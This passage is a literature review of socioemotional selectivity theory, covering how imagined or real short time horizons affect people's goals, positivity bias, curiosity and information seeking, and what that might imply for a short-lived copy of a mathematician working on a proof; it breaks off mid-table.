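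Imagining either a shorter or a longer life increased people's negative feelings and left their positive feelings about the same. A shorter future may still change how people want to feel. In *Limited Time Perspective Increases the Value of Calm*, Jiang, Fung and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned participants to imagine limited or expanded time, and those who imagined limited time placed more value on calm and similar quiet, pleasant states. A copy that wanted calm might find it in a quiet half hour of mathematics, or it might want to avoid work with a deadline.

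### Whether people turn away from bad news

The positivity effect, a tendency to remember pleasant material better than unpleasant material, is a better test of whether a short horizon changes people's preferences than their goals or whom they choose to spend time with. Nobody has any later use for a photograph of a snake or a puppy seen in a psychology experiment, so having less time gives people no practical reason to remember more of the puppy photographs.

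The early experiments were inconclusive. In a 2012 study by Kellough and Knight, young adults who imagined it was their graduation day judged the emotions in photographs of faces no more positively than young adults given no instructions. But older adults who imagined having 20 extra years judged ambiguous faces less positively. Graduation may have been a poor choice of ending, since it also opens up new careers and places to live.

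Barber, Opitz and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking about a limited future enhances the positivity*, used a more direct pair of scenarios. Some participants planned for a future in which they had six months to live, and others for one in which they would reach 120. Both groups were told to assume good health. For at least five minutes, they wrote about how this lifespan would affect their spending and activities, what goals they would have, and how they would spend their last day (the first group) or their days after 100 (the second).

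One younger participant, imagining they had six months left, said they would spend most of their savings on themselves and their loved ones, practise their religion and "make others smile". An older participant wanted to drive a Ferrari, scan old photographs and get on with a model boat, but also to help young people and interest them in science. This participant would also give more time to hobbies "in lieu of work", and someone relying on a copy would worry about it doing the same.

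In the first experiment, 77 younger and 76 older adults then watched 70 pictures, each for two seconds, and described as many as they could remember. Twenty-eight pictures were positive, 28 negative and 14 neutral. Barber and colleagues scored each person's memory as follows:

positivity = (positive pictures recalled − negative pictures recalled) / all pictures recalled

People who imagined having six months left scored slightly higher in both age groups. Younger adults who imagined living to 120 recalled an average of 8.5 positive and 9.2 negative pictures, while those who imagined having six months recalled 8.2 and 8.1. Among older adults, the averages were 8.8 and 8.1 for those who imagined living to 120, and 9.8 and 8.3 for those who imagined having six months.

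The second experiment took place online, with 111 people whose average age was 32, and added a control group who wrote about their day. This time 14 pictures counted, and the memory test came as a surprise. Participants who imagined having six months left recalled 2.0 negative pictures on average, against 2.3 in the group who imagined a long future and 2.5 in the control group. They recalled about as many positive pictures as the control group did. Their scores for favoring positive pictures over negative ones were clearly higher than the control group's, but the difference from the long-future group fell just short of statistical significance.

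Writing about having six months to live also put people in a worse mood. They rated their mood 60 out of 100, compared with 72 for the group with a long future and 76 for the control group. People in a bad mood tended to remember fewer positive pictures, so mood cannot explain why this group remembered relatively more of them. When Barber and colleagues controlled for mood, the effect of imagining a short future grew.

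However, the two scenarios differed in more than time. The instructions for the six-month future also said that people spend too little time focusing on the present moment, and those for the long future said that people spend too little time planning ahead. This advice matched what SST predicts people will do, so either the advice or the imagined lifespan could have affected what participants remembered.

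In *Limited time horizons lead to the positivity effect in attention*, Zsoldos and Hot (2024) studied attention instead of memory. They used a dot-probe task, in which pictures appear briefly and a mark then replaces one of them. If people respond faster when the mark replaces a positive picture, they were probably already looking there. The 31 older adults were drawn to positive pictures over negative ones, as were 40 young adults whom the researchers had led to feel that they had less time left, but a control group of 52 young adults was not. The bias did not correlate with how participants felt, so looking at pleasant pictures did not seem to improve their mood.

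A much larger set of experiments gave different results. In *About time?* (in press), Kennedy and Mather used Barber's writing exercise with 236, 431 and 259 students. Mather had also worked on the 2016 experiments.

In their attention task, participants see seventeen pictures for a tenth of a second each and have to say which way one landscape among them has been turned on its side. People often miss the landscape if a strongly emotional picture comes just before it. Kennedy and colleagues had previously found that positive pictures distract older adults more than they distract younger adults, and negative pictures less. If older adults respond this way because they feel that their time is short, young adults who imagine having six months to live should respond similarly.

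Kennedy and Mather did not detect an effect of imagined lifespan on the emotional bias. An early analysis of the first experiment had found a small effect, but it disappeared when they removed one participant who had skipped the writing task. They registered their plan for the second experiment in advance and found no effect. By their calculations, the data from that experiment were about eight times as likely if the imagined lifespan had no effect on the bias as if it had one. For the third experiment, the figure was about nine.

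The third experiment also included a memory task modelled on Barber's, which every student completed twice, once after each scenario. Overall, the imagined lifespan did not change which pictures they remembered. Among students who wrote about the six-month future first, it had the opposite of the effect the theory predicts. They recalled fewer positive pictures than negative ones after imagining that they would soon die.

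Kennedy and Mather suggest several reasons. They had told students to keep the scenario in mind during the tasks, whereas Barber and colleagues presented the writing and the pictures as unrelated. A 19-year-old who consciously thinks about dying in six months may mainly feel dread. Some students also gave answers that blurred the difference between the scenarios, such as wanting to spend their long lives with the people they love.

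The exercise may not change how much time people feel they have. In the first two experiments, students who had imagined having six months left and students who had imagined living to 120 gave similar answers when Kennedy and Mather later asked how far through life they were and how open their future seemed. Barber and colleagues had tested the exercise on 251 other people, and it explained only about 2% of the variation in how far through life they felt. If the exercise doesn't shorten people's time horizons, Kennedy and Mather's results are weak evidence against SST. Barber's results would also be weak evidence for it, because something else must have affected what people remembered.

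Zsoldos and Hot gave people more time to respond to each picture, and a short horizon may affect attention only when people have that time. But their groups were small, and Kennedy and Mather point out that even the young control group leaned somewhat towards positive pictures. The larger experiments deserve more weight. So far there is no solid evidence that imagining a short future makes people turn away from bad news, so there is little reason to expect a copy to avoid looking for mistakes in its own proof.

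### Imagined endings and real work

In all these experiments, people know that the ending isn't real. A student who writes that she would spend her last six months with her family may be reporting what she would do, or what she thinks a dying person ought to do. She could have picked up that second idea from films in which a dying man makes peace with his children. She also doesn't have to act on her answer by leaving her course or spending her savings.

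People can often guess what the researchers are looking for. In the team experiment and the Romanian one, each person answered the same question more than once, and the obvious difference each time was how long they had left. A cooperative participant might well conclude that their answer was supposed to change. Workers chose the familiar team somewhat more often when they imagined being laid off if they had already answered the question about a later retirement. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for Barber's second experiment, because participants did not know there would be a memory test.

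The endings in these experiments are also much further away than a copy's. The emigrants have a few weeks, the writers six months and the workers a year, while the young Romanians still have most of their lives. People who imagine having six months fill them with visits and travel, and that is long enough to see everyone who matters to them. A copy with 15 minutes can do none of this, and has only a question, its own thoughts and perhaps the option of passing on smaller questions. What people say they would choose with so many options may be a poor guide to what they would do with as few as a copy has.

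None of the experiments set out to measure how hard people work at something they have agreed to do. The nearest evidence is overall performance on the memory and attention tasks. Barber's participants recalled about as many pictures after imagining six months to live as after imagining a life of 120 years. In Kennedy and Mather's first two experiments, students spent about 15 minutes looking for sideways landscapes in 192 of the flashing sequences. Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between those who had just described their own last day and those given other scenarios.

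This is only weak evidence that a copy would keep working. The students were earning course credit that they would still need next term. Kennedy and Mather also excluded anyone who scored below 55% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. That rule is sensible for a study of attention, but it removes the people who might have stopped trying.

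## Older adults: goals, curiosity and the search for information

Studies of older adults avoid the main weakness of experiments that ask students to imagine having six months left, because older adults really do have less time left and have had years to get used to it. But researchers can't randomly assign people to an age, and a 75-year-old usually differs from a 25-year-old in health, memory, upbringing and knowledge as well as in time left.

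### What people say matters to them

Older adults seem to give more of their attention to emotional goals than young adults do. *Future Time Perspective, Priority of Social Goals, and Friend Networks* (Bae, Jeon and Walker, 2022) describes a study in which young and older adults wrote down three important events every day for two weeks. Older adults recorded about twice as many events connected with emotional goals. But young adults also recorded more of these events than events connected with learning, so the difference is one of degree.

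Geiger (2017), in *Testing a Values-Based Approach to Healthcare Decision-Making in Older Adults*, asked 90 people aged 60 to 85 and 90 aged 18 to 25 how important various areas of life were to them. Younger people gave higher ratings to education, work and parenting, as one would expect of students with most of their working lives ahead of them. Older people gave higher ratings to community life and to looking after their bodies. Their higher rating for looking after their bodies fits SST rather badly, because much of the benefit of exercise comes later.

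Bae and colleagues surveyed 271 older Koreans with an average age of 73 and compared them by how old they felt. People who felt at least six years younger than they were scored about 3.2 out of 7 on the future time perspective scale, against 2.5 for people who felt more than ten years older. The first group also rated emotional goals, such as knowing their own feelings well, higher than the second group did (3.8 out of 5, against 3.2). This is the opposite of what we would expect if a long horizon made emotional goals less important.

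They also gave higher ratings to making their own decisions and to having friends who accept them. People who feel young for their age may be healthier and care more about everything. SST is about the relative importance of goals, so a survey that made people rank their goals would have tested it better.

### General curiosity and particular questions

General curiosity declines with age, but curiosity about the answer to a specific question seems to increase. Whatley, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity across the adult lifespan*, measured both in 1,218 Americans aged 20 to 84. For general curiosity, participants rated ten statements such as "I enjoy exploring new ideas". They also each saw 63 trivia questions, including one about the name of the biggest constellation in the sky (Hydra). For each question, they had 20 seconds to guess the answer, rated from 1 to 10 how curious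 they were to learn it, and then saw it.

The correlation with age was −0.18 for general curiosity and 0.16 for curiosity about the trivia questions. Age accounts for only about 3% of the variation in each. But the researchers had registered both predictions in advance, after a pilot study of 193 people gave similar results. In a later, unplanned analysis, curiosity about the questions appeared to be lowest in middle age and highest in old age.

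The timing of the rewards may explain this. Broad curiosity about new ideas is most useful to someone with years to use them, while the small pleasure of learning about Hydra comes within a minute. Whatley and colleagues offer another explanation, that older people know more and can connect a new question to what they already know. That may be right, but the older participants guessed slightly fewer answers correctly than the younger ones and were less confident in their guesses.

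Like these participants, a copy would start with a definite question, so the result is mildly encouraging. However, the participants got every answer without working for it. One statement on the general scale is closer to what a copy would need: "I spend hours on a problem because I can't rest without the answer." The score averages all ten statements, so it's unclear whether people agree with this one less as they get older.

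Whatley and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Fastrich and others, in which older adults preferred to find out more about one topic while younger adults preferred to move on to new ones. A narrow subquestion would suit the older adults' preference. *Age differences in the conceptualization and experience of curiosity* (Hirsch, Virk and colleagues, 2026) reports that older adults more often mentioned the social side of curiosity when asked what it was like. If part of the pleasure of finding something out is telling a friend, a copy working alone might find the work less satisfying.

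### How much people look up before they decide

*Information Avoidance in Decision Making* (Deng, Nolte and Loeckenhoff, 2020) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Mata and Nunes, which found that older adults generally look for less information before making a decision. Geiger gives examples from medicine. Older patients ask their doctors for less information, are less likely to want a second opinion and spend less time reading medicine labels.

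Older adults are also more likely to avoid making a decision. In *To Choose or Not to Choose*, Nolte and Löckenhoff (2023) offered 432 adults four decisions about health or shopping, which they could make or avoid, and found that avoidance increased with age. But people who avoid a decision may still have thought about it. In *Age Differences in Open-Ended Decision Evaluations and Their Implications for Decision Avoidance*, Nolte and Löckenhoff (2024) asked 227 adults to write down what they liked and disliked about the options before choosing or declining to choose. Older adults again avoided more decisions, but they wrote as much as younger adults (the average across the sample was 33 words).

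Older adults wrote as much as anyone else in those assigned evaluations. They might have written less carefully, and writing 33 words is a weak test of stamina. Still, they did the work that came before the decision, even though they wanted less to do with it.

How much older people look up also depends on the subject. Shavit and Carstensen (2020), in *Age Associated With Preference for More and Emotionally Meaningful Information*, invited 262 adults aged 18 to 93 to take part in a hypothetical activity. Before saying how interested they were, participants could open any of 12 cells in a grid, each describing either the activity's emotional benefits or its benefits for the future. Older people opened more cells than younger people and preferred the ones about emotional benefits. They did this even though they remembered less of what they read, so the effort of taking in information had not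 deterred them.

Shavit and Carstensen had predicted this, reasoning that people value their time more as it becomes scarce and so take more care over how they spend it. The psychologist Thomas Hess has an explanation that doesn't involve time. He argues that mental effort becomes more taxing as people age, so they save it for tasks that matter to them personally. A review, *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults*, adds that older people may be less confident in their memory and ability with numbers, which would also make them put less effort into some decisions.

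These explanations have different implications for a copy. A copy of a 30-year-old would find thinking no harder than the original does and would be just as confident, so neither difficulty nor low confidence would give it a reason to save effort. But it might well question whether working on the lemma was a good use of its hour.

### An instruction to focus on the facts

In a 2007 experiment, Corinna Löckenhoff and Carstensen directly tested whether an assigned goal can override a preferred one. Older and younger adults used a computer program to choose a physician and a health plan. According to Geiger, who later used the same program, it offers four physicians and four plans, each rated on several characteristics, such as a physician's medical school and interpersonal skills, and no option is better than the others overall.

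The ratings are hidden in a grid, and the participant clicks on a cell to read one. White cells contain good ratings, dark cells bad ones and grey cells average ones, so participants can tell where the bad ratings are and avoid them. The positivity score is calculated as it was in Barber's experiments, but from cells opened instead of pictures remembered. A score below zero means the participant opened more dark cells than white ones.

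Without special instructions, older adults opened a larger share of positive cells than younger adults and remembered more good things about the option they had chosen. Reed and Carstensen (2012) report in *The Theory Behind the Age-Related Positivity Effect* that when the researchers asked participants to "please focus on specific facts and details", the age difference in what they opened disappeared. If older people had opened fewer negative cells because they couldn't cope with negative information, one sentence of instruction should not have changed this.

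According to Geiger, though, older adults who set aside their emotional focus in this way tended to feel less positive afterwards. In 2008, Löckenhoff and Carstensen asked older adults to choose a health plan for a younger person, and found that they paid less attention to the positive information than usual and also enjoyed the experience less. This version of the task is closer to a copy's situation, because a copy would also be working for someone else.

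Everyone in these experiments was already doing the task, and the instruction changed only how they did it. Participants could act on their preference for good news by clicking on white cells instead of dark ones, a much smaller departure than giving up on the decision. So the experiments are good evidence that a short, clear instruction can make people examine unwelcome facts for a few minutes, but weaker evidence about whether someone who would rather do something else altogether would keep working for an hour.

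Instructions also affect the results of memory studies. Kennedy and colleagues (2004) asked people to recall how they had felt in the past. Reed and Carstensen report that, with open-ended instructions, the oldest participants remembered the past more positively than the youngest. When asked to focus on accuracy, both age groups remembered it as worse than it had been, and when asked to focus on emotion, both remembered it as better. Grühn and colleagues (2005) told participants to recall as many words as possible from a list, and both age groups recalled more negative words than positive ones.

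Favouring pleasant material also seems to take some mental effort. Mather and Knight had people look at emotional pictures while listening for changes in a series of sounds. With divided attention, older adults remembered a greater proportion of negative pictures than younger adults did, the reverse of the usual pattern. If this applies to copies, one absorbed in a difficult proof would have little attention left to steer its thoughts towards something nicer.

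### Following the instruction and doing the work well

Following an instruction can make people do worse. In *Following your heart or your head*, Mikels, Löckenhoff and Maglio (2010) gave 60 younger and 60 older adults health-care choices that required them to keep several pieces of information in mind. Some participants had to focus on the details and report them before choosing, others had to focus on their feelings about the options, and a control group received no instructions.

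Younger adults chose better when they concentrated on details than when they had no instructions. Older adults who concentrated on details chose worse than those in either of the other two groups. The most likely reason is that reporting details relies on memory, which declines with age, while emotional judgement holds up better. A copy of a young mathematician should respond as the younger adults did, but the older adults' results suggest that adopting a given goal doesn't always improve people's work.

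Geiger tried a less direct way of changing people's goals, and it didn't work. Before using the decision program, a third of the participants spent six minutes writing about why gathering information was important in their lives. Another third wrote about the value they had rated highest, and the rest wrote about why something they cared little about might matter to someone else. None of this reliably changed which cells people opened or how many, in either age group. The differences between the age groups were much clearer:

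| Average | Older adults | Younger adults |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent choosing a health plan | 89 | 51 |
| Seconds spent choosing a physician | 98 | 47 |
| Clicks on cells, health plan | 35 | 26 |
| Clicks on cells, physician | 40 | 27 |
| Positivity score, health plan | 0.00 | −0.22 |
| Positivity score, physician | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Seconds spent on an unsolvable anagram | 63 | 89 |

Contrary to the meta-analysis, the older adults looked at more information than the younger ones. There were only 16 cells, four characteristics for each of four options, so some of their clicks must have reopened cells they had already read. People with weaker short-term memory would need to do this more often. Geiger also recruited some of the older participants through university courses for retired people, which probably attract the unusually curious. The younger participants were psychology students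 earning course credit, who had less reason to spend time on the task.

The failure of the writing task doesn't refute the 2007 experiment, because the instructions were different. Löckenhoff and Carstensen told people what to do with the cells in front of them, while Geiger had people reflect on the value of information in general and then keep it in mind. For a system like HCH, a specific instruction to check for errors might therefore work where a general reminder that accuracy matters would not. Older people who had written about gathering information were also less satisfied with their choices (3.6 on a seven-point scale) than younger people who had done the same (4.7).

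The anagram is the only direct measure of persistence in this group of studies. Participants tried to solve it in their heads and could stop whenever they liked. Older adults gave up after about a minute on average, 26 seconds sooner than younger adults. The anagram had no solution, so giving up sooner was not really a mistake. The difference fits the idea that people with less time left are less willing to spend it on a pointless puzzle, but the older adults may also have been tired, because they had just spent almost twice as long as the younger adults on the health decisions.

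A personal stake in a decision can have a similar effect to instructions. English and Carstensen compared older adults in good and poor health in *Does positivity operate when the stakes are high* (2015). Those in poor health had a weaker preference for positive information when the decision was about health care, but Reed and Carstensen report that health made no difference for choices such as which car to pick. Avoiding bad news about a surgeon is dangerous for someone who may need surgery. A copy has no personal stake in whether lemma Aa is true, so any motive to look for flaws would have to come from the assignment or from concern for whoever needs the proof.

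### Whether perceived time explains the differences

If a shorter time horizon is behind these age differences, they should shrink when researchers compare people with similar horizons.

Grühn, Sharifian and Chu, in *The limits of a limited future time perspective in explaining age differences* (2016), tested this with combined data from 2,504 adults aged 17 to 87. Older adults reported a more limited future. They also had greater well-being, more positive emotions and more empathy, as SST would predict. But people who reported a more limited future tended to have less of each, even after the researchers controlled for health.

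An example with invented numbers shows why this is a problem for the theory. Suppose people's scores for how open their future seems fall by half a point per decade of age, and each point lost lowers well-being by 0.2 points. The shrinking horizon then lowers well-being by 0.1 points per decade. If well-being still rises by 0.1 points per decade, something else about getting older must be adding 0.2. In this example, the shrinking horizon doesn't cause the improvement, and well-being would rise more if people could age without their horizon shrinking.

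Strough and colleagues found this pattern for preoccupation with bad events. Older people were less preoccupied than younger people, and the gap widened once the researchers took perceived time into account. The evidence that time perspective explains the positivity effect is not much stronger. Chu and Carstensen acknowledge several studies in which people with a limited future time perspective showed no greater bias towards positive material. In one test of memory for emotional material, for example, age predicted how positive people's memories were, but time perspective did not.

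The results for curiosity and information support SST somewhat better. Whatley and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chu, Tsai and Fung suggesting that older people are less curious in general partly because they see less time ahead. In Geiger's study, future time perspective and mood together accounted for part of the age differences in how people handled the health information. These findings concern goals and attention rather than happiness, but they are fewer and also only correlational.

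The scale may be at fault. In *Positivity in Younger and in Older Age* (2020), researchers in Germany tracked the eye movements of 73 younger and 56 older adults looking at pairs of faces. Over the whole viewing period, older adults showed no greater preference for the happier face than younger adults did, but they did turn towards it in the later part. Older adults who saw their future as more limited turned towards it more strongly, as SST predicts. Among younger adults, the relation was reversed.

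The researchers suggest that the same answer means different things at different ages. A 70-year-old who sees few opportunities ahead may be realistic, while a 25-year-old who gives the same answer is probably pessimistic, unhappy or ill. When researchers control for age, they compare people of the same age, and much of the difference between those who see a "limited" future and those who see an "open" one may then be pessimism. That could produce Grühn and colleagues' result even if SST were true. But the eye-tracking study had only 129 people, so it could detect an age difference of this kind only if it was at least medium-sized.

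### Valuing the time that is left

Carstensen's group blames the old scale for such results and has since tested its new one, the Appreciation of Remaining Time scale. In *Appreciation of Time and Emotional Well-Being in Adulthood*, Growney, Matteson and Carstensen (2025) gave it to 406 adults aged 18 to 90. Older people appreciated their remaining time more, and people who appreciated it more had greater well-being and a stronger preference for emotionally close company. The new scale also measured something different from gratitude, savouring good experiences and existing measures of time perspective.

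Researchers outside the group have since repeated the test. Mooney and Best (2026), in *Time, Age, and Well-Being*, found that appreciation of remaining time, future time perspective and future self-continuity (a person's sense of connection with their future self) each accounted for part of the relation between age and well-being. Future self-continuity differs from a time horizon, and it mattered over and above how much time people thought they had, so the study supports a rival explanation as well as the new scale.

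A statistical link like this doesn't show which causes which, since happy people may appreciate their time because they are happy. The new scale also measures something narrower and more favourable than how much time people have, so it would be surprising if high scorers were unhappy. To support SST properly, researchers would need to show that shortening people's horizons makes them appreciate their time more, and that their goals then change.

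Another possibility is that older people benefit mainly because they can stop preparing for the future. In *Future Preoccupation and Well-Being*, a preliminary study of 101 adults, Chu, Matteson and Carstensen (2023) found a trend for older people to worry less about such preparation, and less worry went with more savouring of time and greater well-being. A copy might benefit in the same way, since it has no career, rent or retirement to plan for and could in principle give its whole attention to the lemma.

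However, older people don't appear to live more in the present from moment to moment. In *Thinking About Time Influences Emotional Experience Differently in Older and Younger Adults*, Chen, Growney and Carstensen (2023) contacted 190 people aged 18 to 94 five times a day for a week and asked how they felt and whether they were thinking about the past, present or future. How often people thought about each did not vary with age. People felt better when they were thinking about the present, but this effect was weaker in older adults. Someone can still have present-oriented goals while thinking about next week, but SST would have been easier to defend if older people had thought about the present more often.

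If Carstensen's group is right about appreciation, the theory may not apply to short-lived copies. Older people have had years to learn to value the time they have left. A copy that discovers it has 40 minutes to live might value that time, or it might feel cheated or afraid. None of these studies includes anyone who learned so suddenly that they had little time left.

### What else comes with age

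Poor health is an alternative explanation for many of these differences, because people who are ill or in pain may look up less information and stay at home more, whatever they think about the future. Researchers can control for health, as Grühn and colleagues did. But illness also gives people good reason to think they have less time, so controlling for it may remove some of the effect of a short time horizon.

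Mental decline explains some findings better than others. It could easily account for the older adults' trouble with detailed instructions in Mikels and colleagues' experiment. But it is a poor explanation of the positivity effect, which Reed and Carstensen report is strongest in older people with good control over their attention. In a study they cite, people with Alzheimer's disease remembered a greater proportion of negative words than healthy people, young or old.

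Almost all of these studies compare people of different ages at one time, so they also compare generations. Someone born in 1940 may ask a doctor few questions because they grew up when patients didn't, and may have asked just as few at 30. Geiger notes that nobody has established how much of the difference in medical decisions comes from generation. Researchers can separate age from generation by following the same people for years. Whatley and colleagues mention some evidence from studies like this that people seek less information as they get older, though the decline may differ between men and women.

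Finally, people who know more have less need to look things up, just as they have less need to explore. A woman who has chosen health plans for 40 years knows which details matter and can reasonably stop reading sooner.

A copy of a 30-year-old should not show any age differences that come from health, memory, generation or knowledge. Researchers have had the most trouble confirming the differences that come from perceived time.

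## Serious illness, epidemics and political endings

A serious illness can leave a 37-year-old with as little time left as someone twice that age, but without an old person's memory, upbringing or knowledge. Psychologists can therefore compare ill and healthy people of about the same age, which avoids most of the problems of comparing old and young. Epidemics and political upheavals can also make an ending feel close, even for healthy people. But researchers can't randomly assign people to cancer or an epidemic, and both bring pain, fear or isolation as well as a shorter future.

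### How men with HIV thought about other people

Carstensen and Fredrickson (1998), in *Influence of HIV Status and Age on Cognitive Representations of Others*, used a card-sorting task to study what people consider when they think about possible company. Each card described someone the participant might spend time with. Participants imagined how it would feel to be with each person, then grouped the cards that seemed similar.

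Nobody told participants what to sort by, so the researchers had to work it out from the piles. Suppose a man puts his sister with an old friend, and a rude neighbour with a dull colleague. He is probably sorting people by how much he would enjoy their company. If he puts his sister with the neighbour because he will see both for years, he is sorting by future contact. He could also sort by what he might learn from them. A statistical method called multidimensional scaling estimates how much each consideration matters to a group of people.

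Among participants aged 18 to 88, the older people relied more on feelings when they sorted people into piles. Carstensen and Fredrickson then gave the task to three groups of young gay men of similar age: men without HIV, men with HIV but no symptoms, and men with symptoms. *Living With Limited Time* (Sullivan-Singh, Stanton and Low, 2015) gives their average age as 37. Like the older people, the men with symptoms relied more on feelings than the other two groups did.

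This is some of the best evidence for SST, because age can't explain the result and participants would have found it hard to guess what the researchers wanted. However, the men without symptoms also knew they carried a deadly virus. If that knowledge were enough to change how people judge possible companions, these men should have sorted their cards more like the men with symptoms. Perhaps death didn't feel close until symptoms appeared. But illness could also have changed how the men sorted their cards directly, since a man who needs care has good reason to notice who is pleasant to be with.

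### Goals after a cancer diagnosis

Ingwald, Mussehl and Gaschler (2026), in *Socio-Emotional Selectivity in Patients With Severe Chronic or Life-Threatening Conditions*, describe a 2006 study in which Martin Pinquart and Rainer Silbereisen interviewed people who had just learned they had cancer. These patients preferred familiar, emotionally close people to new acquaintances more often than healthy people did, and the difference was largest among young and middle-aged patients. Over the next six months, patients who thought their treatment was working became more interested in widening their social circle.

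That later change resembles what happened when older people imagined living 20 years longer and lost their preference for familiar company. It is good evidence that the preference can reverse when people come to expect more time. But patients who think their treatment is working probably also feel stronger and less afraid, and either could make them more sociable.

Sullivan-Singh and colleagues asked about goals in general instead of the company people prefer. They interviewed 113 women whose breast cancer had spread to other parts of the body (metastatic cancer), with an average age of 57, and 50 women without cancer, with an average age of 53. Each woman listed up to 20 things she was trying to do in everyday life, and two raters judged which of six descriptions fitted each goal. A goal could fit several or none.

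| What the goal involved | Women with metastatic cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoying the present | 78% of goals | 61% of goals |
| Emotional satisfaction | 76% | 62% |
| Time with people close to them | 32% | 24% |
| Planning for the future | 32% | 42% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 14% | 10% |
| New or more distant people | 19% | 16% |

The differences in enjoying the present, emotional satisfaction and planning for the future were statistically reliable, but the other three could easily be due to chance. So women with cancer had a larger share of goals about the present and their feelings, but no smaller a share about learning. They also listed fewer goals overall, about 6.5 each compared with 8.9 in the other group. In both groups, that works out to roughly five goals per woman about enjoying the present and one about learning.

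SST is about the relative importance of goals, and the balance between emotional and knowledge goals did shift as predicted, because emotional goals took a larger share. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues suggest that when people's time shrinks suddenly, they may put more weight on emotional goals without necessarily putting less on others. A copy that responded this way would still be interested in its lemma, though its feelings would matter more to it.

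Some knowledge also becomes more useful when people fall ill. The raters classed "learn more about my disease and drugs" as a long-horizon goal, though a patient could use that knowledge at her next appointment. This fits the logic of exploration, since information is worth having when the person will use it soon. The raters knew which women had cancer, which may have influenced their borderline judgements.

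The drop in planning may also occur because some goals have become unreachable. *Situational and Dispositional Goal Adjustment* (Thompson, Stanton and Bower, 2013) draws on theories that people are better off giving up goals they can no longer reach, especially if they take up others. A woman whose treatment makes travel impossible may drop her plan to see Japan even if she expects to live for decades. A healthy copy would have no such reason to stop working on a proof it has time to finish.

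The women's goals may have taken years to change. Emotional satisfaction figured in an estimated 70% of goals among women who had learned of their metastatic cancer about three months earlier, and 79% among those who had known for about five years. Knowledge goals were at 13% or 14% in both groups. The researchers interviewed each woman about her goals only once, so this compares different women, and those who survive five years may differ from the rest. But if people do need years to adjust, a copy that lasts an hour might keep the goals it started with.

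The women with cancer did not show a clearly stronger positivity effect than the healthy women. In a dot-probe task with 85 of the women with cancer and 49 of the healthy women, neither group looked more at happy faces than at neutral ones. Both groups remembered faces better if they had first seen them in a pair that included a happy face, with no clear difference between the groups. The women with cancer had just talked about how the diagnosis had affected their lives, which upset many of them and may have hidden a bias towards pleasant things. Still, the result agrees with Kennedy and Mather's large experiments, in which students who imagined dying in six months did not turn away from unpleasant pictures.

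Awareness of a short future could also be distracting. Sullivan-Singh and colleagues followed 91 of the women with cancer for three months and asked how often thoughts about the cancer intruded. Among the 31 unmarried women, those whose goals more often concerned the present, feelings and close company later had fewer intrusive thoughts. The 60 married women showed no such link. A copy that kept thinking about its own end would get less done on the lemma, even if it still cared about the answer.

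Ingwald and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude from 13 studies of cancer and Alzheimer's disease that the findings consistently support SST. They count Sullivan-Singh's study as evidence that patients put more weight on emotional closeness, although the difference in goals about close company was not reliable. By their own assessment, nine of the 13 studies had a moderate to higher risk of bias. The other four were about whether social support goes with better well-being, which nobody disputes.

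None of the 13 studies directly tested whether patients' sense of time explained their preferences. According to *Experience of Time and Subjective Age When Facing a Limited Lifetime*, older adults with advanced cancer see their remaining time as a limited resource more strongly than other older adults do. But researchers have yet to show that this feeling, rather than the illness itself, changes patients' goals.

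### Working with a terminal diagnosis

Many people with incurable cancer keep working for at least a while. In a 2016 study of working-age patients with metastatic cancer in the United States, Amye Tevaarwerk and colleagues found that about 35% were still working full-time or part-time, while about 45% had stopped because of their illness. Patients in better physical condition were more likely to be working.

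Employment figures don't reveal much about what patients wanted. Someone who stops working may be exhausted, and someone who continues may need the salary or, in the United States, the health insurance tied to the job. A copy would have neither a failing body nor bills to pay, so it would lack the main practical reasons for stopping or continuing. The figures also don't show how carefully people work once they know they are dying.

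SST predicts that a dying nurse will be less interested in a training course that would qualify her for promotion in five years. It doesn't predict that dying people will leave their jobs. If the nurse loves her patients, she has an emotionally meaningful reason to go to work, and she already knows how to do it.

The way researchers classify goals can hide this distinction. In a study by Sullivan-Singh and colleagues, for example, raters classed "organize my materials for my job" as a long-horizon goal. A woman might write that because she wants to stay organized for the next ten years, or because she wants to leave everything in order for whoever takes over. In the second case she is much more like a copy, because she is doing dull work for someone who will continue after she is gone.

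Creative work often combines present enjoyment with some later result. *Time's scarcity promotes emotional savoring*, an article from ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, quotes Jaouad, a writer with a serious illness. She describes hours of painting and a garden where hundreds of bulbs were planted over the winter to flower in spring. The article presents her priorities as a perfect match for SST, but planting bulbs is also a small investment in the future. Unlike a copy given a lemma to prove, she chose her projects herself.

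### A handover, an attack and an epidemic

People in Hong Kong knew for more than a decade that British rule would end on July 1, 1997, when the territory would return to China. *Influence of time on social preferences* reports surveys that Fung, Carstensen and Lutz conducted there a year before the handover, two months before it and a year after it. A year before the handover, only older people preferred familiar company. Two months before it, younger people preferred familiar company too, but a year after it they no longer did.

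Ageing can't explain a preference that comes and goes within two years. Unlike illness and epidemics, the handover didn't threaten anyone with imminent death. Its effect is strange, though, because the end of British rule didn't reduce the years that a 25-year-old who planned to stay in Hong Kong had to benefit from a new friendship.

Perhaps people respond to a general sense that something is ending, whether or not it affects how long they can use what they learn. That would support the stronger reading of SST, in which a short horizon changes what people want. A more ordinary explanation is that many families were emigrating and others were considering it, so young people had reason to see relatives while they could. General anxiety about the new government could also have made familiar company more attractive.

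Younger people knew the date a year ahead but showed no preference for familiar company then, so knowing it was evidently not enough to produce the change. If the change depends on how close the ending is, a copy should feel the effect from the start, because its ending would always be close.

In 2006, Fung and Carstensen published similar results for two threats to life. According to Jiang and Carstensen's summary, younger people's social preferences resembled older people's shortly after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, and during the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Hong Kong. After the worst of the epidemic, older people were again more likely than younger people to choose the close partner.

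The attacks reminded people that life is short, but they also made Americans angry and sad and led them to search for explanations, as Small, Lerner and Fischhoff describe in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*. In their national experiment, people prompted to feel anger suggested more causes for the attacks than people prompted to feel sadness. So a threat to life can make people more curious, at least about the threat itself. This kind of curiosity would not help a copy working on a lemma, because the lemma would have nothing to do with why the copy's time was short.

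### The COVID-19 surveys

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jiang and Carstensen registered a plan in advance to survey Americans at the first peak and again once the outbreak was under control. They predicted that the usual age difference in social preferences would be missing at the peak and return later. The table shows how many people chose the relative over the acquaintance and the author.

| Survey | Aged 18–35 | Aged 36–59 | Aged 60 or over |
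|---|---|---|---|
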